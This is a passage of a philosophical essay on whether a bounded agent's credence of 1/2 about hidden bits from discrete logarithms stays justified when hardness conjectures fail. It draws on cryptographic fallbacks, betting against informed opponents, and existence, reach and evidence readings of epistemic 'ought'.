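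| Fallback | Longer keys, hybrids and replaceable schemes | Weaker claims and a continued search for better methods |

Cryptography has the advantage that its users choose the questions. An RSA user multiplies two large random primes because such products seem hard to factor, so an average-case assumption fits the situation exactly. An agent has to deal with whatever questions arise, and there is no guarantee that those are random.

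An agent may also need a stronger assumption than a designer does. In McEliece's system, the public key is a table of bits that looks random. In 2026, researchers proposed a method for telling such tables from random ones in quasi-polynomial time, under certain conditions. Saarinen notes that this doesn't threaten the standardized system, because its security proofs never assumed that the tables look random. But an agent that treated a public key as a random table would have to change its credences as soon as it could run the method. Breaking the encryption requires recovering a message, but a slight edge in guessing is enough to make a credence of 1/2 inferior.

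The past matters much more in cryptography, because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and unlock it later. The US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that adversaries are already collecting such data, Sabin reports. A White House order in June contained a similar warning about quantum computers, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). If a medical record has to stay private for 50 years and someone intercepts an encrypted copy today, the record is safe only if the assumption holds until 2076. An agent needs a credence about a hidden bit only until it has acted on that credence.

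### Fallbacks

When Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for structured lattices in November 2026, CIRG recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. It did not advise anyone to abandon the new standards, but it urged standards bodies to approve more kinds of public-key systems, including less efficient ones.

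*Longer keys* provide a margin. If a new idea makes attacks $2^{40}$ times faster, a key that used to take $2^{128}$ steps to break takes only $2^{88}$, while one that took $2^{192}$ still takes $2^{152}$. An agent cannot lengthen the prime in a question that someone else has asked, but it can leave a margin by claiming less. In the example with a 600-digit prime, a predictor needed $6 \times 10^{21}$ steps to be right 51% of the time. If discrete logarithms became $2^{40}$ times faster to compute, it would still need over five billion steps. An agent that claims only that nobody can reach 51% in a billion steps would still be right.

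*Hybrids* protect against the failure of a single assumption. Two people can agree on one key with a lattice scheme and another with an older scheme, and hash the two together. An attacker has to break both schemes to find the result. Wikström (2019) argues in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* that someone who has broken one assumption can use this to reduce people's trust in any other assumption, which is a further reason to combine schemes.

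A standard for beliefs, like a security proof, can rest on two conjectures so that only one needs to be true. Let $b$ be a hidden bit from a discrete logarithm and $c$ a hidden bit from an unrelated lattice problem, and ask whether exactly one of them is 1. A credence of 1/2 is good if *either* problem is hard. If an agent could predict the answer, then given any discrete-logarithm question, it could make up a lattice question for which it knows $c$, predict whether exactly one bit is 1, and so learn about $b$. The same argument works with the roles reversed. Levin's universal one-way function extends this idea by combining every possible candidate. But this helps only an agent that can choose its questions, since an agent asked about $b$ alone gets no protection from a belief about $c$.

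The NSA calls the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms quickly "cryptographic agility". It warned that some protections stay in equipment for its whole working life, so a poor choice now may be expensive to correct.

A forecasting program with the rule "hidden bits get 1/2" built in has the same defect as that equipment. Kosoy's estimator is easier to update, because it tests short programs on practice questions and adopts whichever does best. If someone publishes a fast method for discrete logarithms, the agent can add it to the list of programs to test, and the credences will change without any change to the standard. This flexibility takes extra computing time, much as hybrids use extra bandwidth.

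CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. An agent deciding how far to trust a conjecture needs that information as much as a designer does.

### Does belief have less to lose?

Arguably, a bounded agent should worry less than a cryptographer about the assumption failing. If someone publishes a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms, anyone who relied on their hardness for secrecy loses that secrecy. An agent that stayed at 1/2 on lower-half questions can run the algorithm and reduce its average squared error on them from 0.25 to 0. Its old credences were no less accurate than it had thought.

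The argument is sound if the agent learns the method as soon as anyone else does and nobody is betting against it. Suppose instead that the agent offers even odds of one dollar on each of 1,000 lower-half questions. It expects to break even against opponents who are also guessing, with a standard deviation of about $32, but it loses $1,000 to an opponent who can compute logarithms. Its squared error is 0.25 in both cases, so the score doesn't reflect the difference.

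A careful opponent who knows all the answers would lose some bets on purpose. If the opponent wins only 52% of them, the agent loses about $40, and luck alone produces a loss at least that large about one time in ten. At 55%, the agent loses about $100, which luck would produce only about once in a thousand such series. The opponent can therefore profit for a long time before the agent has good evidence that the assumption has failed.

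Here the agent is in much the same position as the user of a broken cipher. It bears the loss, someone else has the better method, and it may not find out for years. People who rely on its forecasts may also lose, though they never agreed to take that risk.

The agent has one defense that the cipher's user lacks: it can keep its credence at 1/2 but stop offering even odds. Suppose it thinks that 5% of the people who want to bet know the answer and the rest pick a side at random. If someone wants to buy a claim that pays one dollar when $x$ is in the lower half, the claim is true with probability $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$. The agent should therefore charge at least 52.5 cents for the claim and, by the same reasoning, pay at most 47.5 cents.

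To set this margin, the agent has to estimate how many opponents have a better method, which is difficult while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their findings secret.

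## Was an agent wrong to follow a standard whose conjecture later failed?

Suppose an agent spends years answering one kind of question about discrete logarithms. Each time, it sees $y = g^x$ modulo a 600-digit prime, for a new random $x$, and gives credence 1/2 to the claim that $x$ lies in the lower half of its range. Then somebody publishes a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms. The agent's squared error was 0.25 on every question, and with the algorithm it would have been 0.

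The agent thought it was following the rule that a credence is good enough if no efficient procedure could do better. Whether it was wrong depends on what "could do better" covers:

- *Existence:* the agent ought to have the best credence that any efficient algorithm would give, including algorithms nobody has discovered.
- *Reach:* it ought to have the best credence it could get from an algorithm that it was able to find.
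- *Evidence:* it ought to have the best credence in light of its evidence, which includes evidence about whether looking for an algorithm was worth the trouble.

On the existence reading, the agent was wrong from the first question. On the other two it may have done nothing wrong.

Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2026, when Saarinen broke a McEliece challenge. On the existence reading, anyone who had treated its secret as a string of coin tosses was wrong, because the method existed before anyone found it. The refutation of ETH is different. The new algorithms don't help at practical sizes, so they don't show that anyone's credence about an actual formula could have been better.

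### A credence that the agent knows is not the best

Hansson (2010), in *Objective or Subjective 'Ought'?*, distinguishes an objective sense of "ought", which depends on what is true, from a subjective sense, which depends on what you believe to be true. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a rescuer who can press one of three buttons. One of the first two frees all ten prisoners and the other frees none, but she doesn't know which is which. The third is certain to free nine. Objectively, she ought to press the button that frees all ten, but a sensible person presses the third, knowing that it is not the best of the three.

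A credence of 1/2 resembles the third button. The agent knows that one of 0 and 1 would have a squared error of 0, but not which, and guessing between them gives an average error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for staying at 1/2. The agent therefore already knew that 1/2 was imperfect. The new algorithm shows that the agent could have found out which button was which, as if there had been a wiring diagram under the control panel.

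Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* explains how conflicting "oughts" can both be true. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements use the same ranking of outcomes and differ only in what they hold fixed. Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal standards of belief are related in this way. The three readings fit the pattern well, since a lower average error is better on all of them. The existence reading holds only the agent's computing time fixed, while the reach reading also holds fixed the agent's ability to discover things.

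This makes the existence reading an odd compromise, because it excuses an agent for computing slowly but not for being ignorant of a fast method. In *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, Lingamneni (2013) argues that a theory of rationality should separate rationality from insight, which is a reason to excuse both. Such a theory might require people to maximize their expected profit in a game of dice, but not to reinvent the theory of relativity. An agent that failed to discover a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms lacked insight.

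The existence reading is still a reasonable target for design, though it is a poor basis for blame. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian ask for the best program that a given machine can run, and they judge programs because designers control them. Some program always meets this requirement, so in one sense the requirement respects "ought implies can", but the designer still has to find that program.

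### What the agent could have found

The reach reading depends on the word "could", which is ambiguous. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", which is all it would take, but that hardly means you could have won the money.

Skipper and Bjerring try to make "could" precise by counting steps of inference. Their theory gives each agent a number $n$ of steps, and describes what it would believe after *some* process of $n$ steps and after *any* such process. They limit the number of steps because requiring an agent to accept every *obvious* consequence of its beliefs would make it logically omniscient again. Any proof, however long, is a chain of obvious steps, so the agent would have to accept the last line too.

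Neither "some process" nor "any process" fits the agent with the discrete logarithms. Even with a 600-digit prime, checking the right $x$ takes only a few thousand multiplications, so some short process always leads to certainty, because it can start by writing down the right $x$. If that counted as being able to find the answer, the agent would be wrong to assign probability 1/2 even if discrete logarithms were hard. "Any process" is too strict, because doing nothing is also a process and doesn't prove even the easiest theorem.

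A reliable way of choosing the right process seems to be missing. Hughes builds a theory on this idea in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, though for plain belief and not for credences. On this theory, you should suspend judgment about an extremely hard theorem if you would only be guessing. You are required to have a belief only if you reliably get the answer right in situations close to your actual one. Situations in which you have studied mathematics for years and taken drugs that improve your thinking are too remote to count.

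Hughes accepts that this test gives different results for different agents when applied to algorithms. Claude found the core of its refutation of ETH by itself, so the discovery was close for Claude, but it may have been remote for a mathematician working alone. The short solution to 3SUM, which experts had missed for years, is harder to classify as close or remote.

Hughes also considers a taxi driver who won't work out 9 × 12 while crossing a busy roundabout. The driver could easily do the multiplication but is not irrational for leaving it. By contrast, someone who refuses to believe strong evidence that a friend committed murder is not excused by not wanting to believe it. Hughes admits not knowing what separates good excuses from bad ones.

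Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers a similar worry by noting that people also disagree about which kinds of ignorance are culpable, but don't conclude that culpable and blameless ignorance are the same. This reply is fair, but there is a problem with Thorstad's proposal to excuse only the limits of an agent's fixed cognitive architecture. If that architecture could run the undiscovered algorithm, failing to run it seems to count as a poor choice of strategy, which brings back the existence reading. Thorstad can avoid this by appealing to another part of the theory, on which the resources that thinking uses matter as well as the limits.

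### What the evidence supported

The evidence reading has a problem too, though it seems the most forgiving at first. The agent's evidence includes $y$, which logically determines $x$. If evidence supports everything that follows from it, the agent's evidence supported certainty about $x$ all along.

*Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson's review of a book by Julia Staffel, discusses this problem. Two logic students consider a tautology without being able to tell that it is one. One has credence 0.5 in it and the other has credence 1. Staffel suggests that each is rational in a different sense. The evidence supports credence 1, but the student who has it did not arrive at it rationally, whereas the student with credence 0.5 reasoned well. Jackson objects that this requires evidence to fully support every tautology, including those that nobody could recognize even with unlimited time. At the other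 extreme, if evidence supports only what the agent has noticed, agents can use their own carelessness as an excuse. Jackson suspects that the correct view is somewhere between these extremes.

A natural middle position for a bounded agent is that evidence supports what the agent could work out from it with reasonable effort. On this view, the evidence and reach readings differ only when the agent could have found the algorithm but had good reason to think that looking for it would waste time.

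| Situation | Existence | Reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had no realistic way to find the algorithm | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| It could have found the algorithm, but a search looked like a waste of time | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| The algorithm was in a journal, and the agent had reason to look there | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The evidence reading seems the right one for judging blame. The experts who missed the short solution to 3SUM belong in the second row, and it would be harsh to call them irrational for working on problems that looked more promising.

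Thorstad distinguishes two ways of judging such cases. We can judge the inquiry first and then judge the belief by the inquiry that produced it, so that a credence of 1/2 reached by sensible inquiry is itself rational. Or we can judge the two separately and say that a sensible inquiry produced a defective credence. Either way, we should criticize the inquiry only if it was bad.

### Degrees of irrationality

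On a fully idealized standard, the agent was irrational whether or not the conjecture was true, because a coherent agent would have had credence 0 or 1 in it. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that irrationality comes in degrees and that less of it is better, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and guide action better. Jackson explains that Staffel compares rationality to learning a language, where getting closer to perfection brings benefits, and contrasts it with competing for a dream job, where coming second brings none.

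This helps to separate a modest agent from a reckless one, but the result depends on how one measures distance from the ideal. Suppose there are 1,000 lower-half questions, and we measure the error in an agent's credence in each answer and in its opposite. An agent that always assigns 1/2 is off by 0.5 on both, so its absolute distances add up to 1,000. An agent that always assigns 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, and favors the correct answer half the time, is off by 0.1 on both in 500 cases and by 0.9 on both in the other 500, which also adds up to 1,000. Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squares, is about 22 for the first agent and 29 for the second. Staffel discusses both measures, but only the Euclidean one matches the scoring argument for 1/2.

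When somebody finds a fast algorithm, the agent's distance from coherence stays the same on all of these measures, and only the computation needed to reduce it falls. Measures of this kind are therefore little help in deciding whether the conjecture's failure made the agent's old credences worse.

Babic also points out that an incoherent agent that updates by Bayes' rule can become more or less coherent depending on the data it happens to see, so a comparison between two such agents may reflect luck. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, shows that following ideal rules for forming credences doesn't always give non-ideal agents the best results. As a crude example, an agent that copied the ideal agent's confidence without its knowledge would always answer 0 or 1 on lower-half questions and double its average error.

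### What doubt about the conjecture changes

An agent that doubts the conjecture should still stay at 1/2 unless it has a fast algorithm, because the possibility that one exists gives no reason to move up rather than down. Moving to 0.6 without an algorithm raises the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.26, however confident the agent is that one exists. Doubt does change how much searching for an algorithm is worthwhile.

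The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. An agent expects 1,000 more lower-half questions. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a practical algorithm exists, and a 10% chance that it would find the algorithm if so. The chance that a search succeeds is then 0.01, and success would save 0.25 per question. The expected saving is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 2.5$$

units of squared error, out of a total of 250. The agent should search if the search costs less than that.

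This applies a rule from Ian Hacking, which Lingamneni discusses, that an agent should do a computation if the expected gain from knowing its result is at least its cost. In Hacking's example, each step of inference costs 25 cents. If one unit of squared error is worth $10 to the agent, the search is worth $25, enough to pay for 100 of Hacking's steps.

With a million questions to come, the expected saving would be 2,500 units, so an agent that faces many questions has less excuse for not searching, although it should stay at 1/2 in the meantime. If the search lasted for 400 of the 1,000 questions, only the remaining 600 would benefit, and the expected saving would fall to 1.5 units. A failed search would lower the agent's credence that an algorithm exists from 10% to $0.09/0.99$, or about 9.1%. A second search with the same chance of finding an algorithm if one exists would then have an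 expected saving of about 2.3 units.

Lingamneni objects to Hacking's rule because an agent rarely knows how long a hard computation will take. Russell and Subramanian similarly argue that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. In the example, both 10% figures are guesses about mathematics, but a rough guess is often enough. A search that costs $3,000 isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed, because saving all 250 units is worth only $2,500. The guesses matter when the search costs close to $25.

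### A credence in the conjecture itself

The agent's 10% is its credence in a single mathematical claim, that a practical algorithm for discrete logarithms exists. The argument for 1/2 was about averages over random values of $x$, and a single claim has no such values to average over. For any one claim, some trivial program prints the right answer.

The agent could treat the claim as one of a class, such as all well-known hardness conjectures, and look for the best efficient credence for that class. But to show that its credence is the best, it would also have to assume that no efficient method predicts more accurately which hardness conjectures are true. That assumption is itself a single claim in which the agent needs a credence, so a regress begins, with less evidence at each level. The agent can generate as many solved discrete-logarithm questions as it likes, but mathematicians have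 settled only a modest number of famous hardness conjectures, and almost nobody has studied how predictable such conjectures are.

The regress doesn't undermine the credence of 1/2 on the original questions, because the agent should have that credence whatever it thinks of the conjecture. The regress does matter for deciding how long to search and for questions about the conjecture itself, such as whether someone will publish a fast algorithm by 2030.

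### Three ways to stop the regress

A standard can be made conditional on the conjecture, as Lingamneni's paper does openly. One of its criteria assumes P ≠ NP and requires any rule proposed as binding on rational agents to have an efficient algorithm. Another assumes ETH and rejects rules that require solving 3-SAT as lacking content, because in the worst case they amount only to an instruction to try every possibility.

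Lingamneni applies the criteria to betting. Suppose an agent refuses to risk any loss, and someone offers it $n$ bets on statements such as "A and B and not C". Each bet costs 1 dollar and pays $n + 1$ dollars if its statement is true. Buying all of them guarantees a profit if and only if at least one statement is true in every possible case, and checking this is as hard as 3-SAT. A rule that told the agent to take every sure profit would therefore be intractable if P ≠ NP, and would give no useful guidance if ETH is true.

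Since October 2026, only the charge of intractability has had a conjecture to support it. Lingamneni asserted nothing false, because the other criterion was worded with "assume", but that criterion no longer yields any verdicts. A conditional standard remains correct when its conjecture fails, but it stops being useful. An agent that is 90% sure of the conjecture also gets no guidance for the 10% chance that it is false.

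The refutation of ETH weakens the criterion more than the reasoning behind it, since 3-SAT is no easier in practice than before. Lingamneni also doubted, in closing, that any complexity class captures what is practical, and suggested that an ordinary person might be required to find such sure profits only in small problems, perhaps with up to 16 possible cases. The refutation does not affect that suggestion.

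The standard could refer only to known algorithms, so that the agent need only observe that it knows no fast method. This approach can draw on Rogaway's explicit reductions, whose strongest form doesn't require people to understand their own methods. The method could be a sealed device that works, or simply "a brain in your head that does some task well". So if an agent noticed that its hunches about whether a logarithm lies in the lower half of its range were right 60% of the time, it could use them to compute logarithms without knowing where the hunches came from.

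The drawback of judging an agent only by what it knew is that the right credence changes as new results come in, and an agent that never reads journals is always excused. We could also count what the agent could have learned with reasonable effort, but then we have to define reasonable effort, and the agent needs rough probabilities to estimate it.

One option is a standard that needs no conjecture. A logical inductor assigns a price to "ETH is true", as it does to any other sentence, and that price must approach zero once its theorem prover outputs a refutation. This stops the regress, but it doesn't determine what number the agent should use before then. In September 2026, a price of either 97 cents or 3 cents for ETH could have been part of an acceptable record. Kosoy's practice questions would produce a number, but too few similar conjectures have known answers.

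Of these, the repaired version of the appeal to known algorithms is best suited to judging blame, because it depends on what the agent could reasonably have done. It still requires a judgment about the conjecture, but a rough estimate like the one in the search example is enough.

### After the conjecture fails

Once a practical algorithm is public, an agent that has heard of it and has the resources to run it cannot justify staying at 1/2 on any reading. But an agent might learn only that an algorithm exists, because someone has proved this without giving a usable method or is keeping the method secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing with theirs. (Levin's universal search would give the agent a program to run, but not a practical one.) The agent would then know that it was wrong on the existence reading, but 1/2 would still be its best credence.

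The agent doesn't need to correct its old credences, since those questions are settled, but it should check any conclusions it drew from the conjecture. In *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, Schwarz explains that fallible agents have duties that an ideal agent lacks. An agent that never makes arithmetic mistakes would waste time by double-checking a restaurant bill, but the rest of us should sometimes do it. Schwarz also considers someone who gets evidence of having made a mistake in working out that 23 × 17 is 391. That person should usually become less confident of the answer, even though it is correct. Similarly, an agent that has just seen one hardness conjecture fail should become somewhat less confident of closely related ones, even if they are true.

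The agent could deserve blame for having been certain of the conjecture. Its certainty would not have affected its score on the lower-half questions, because 1/2 was right for it anyway. But it would have put the value of any search at zero, even with a billion questions to come. If it updated by Bayes' rule, no evidence against the conjecture could have made it less certain.
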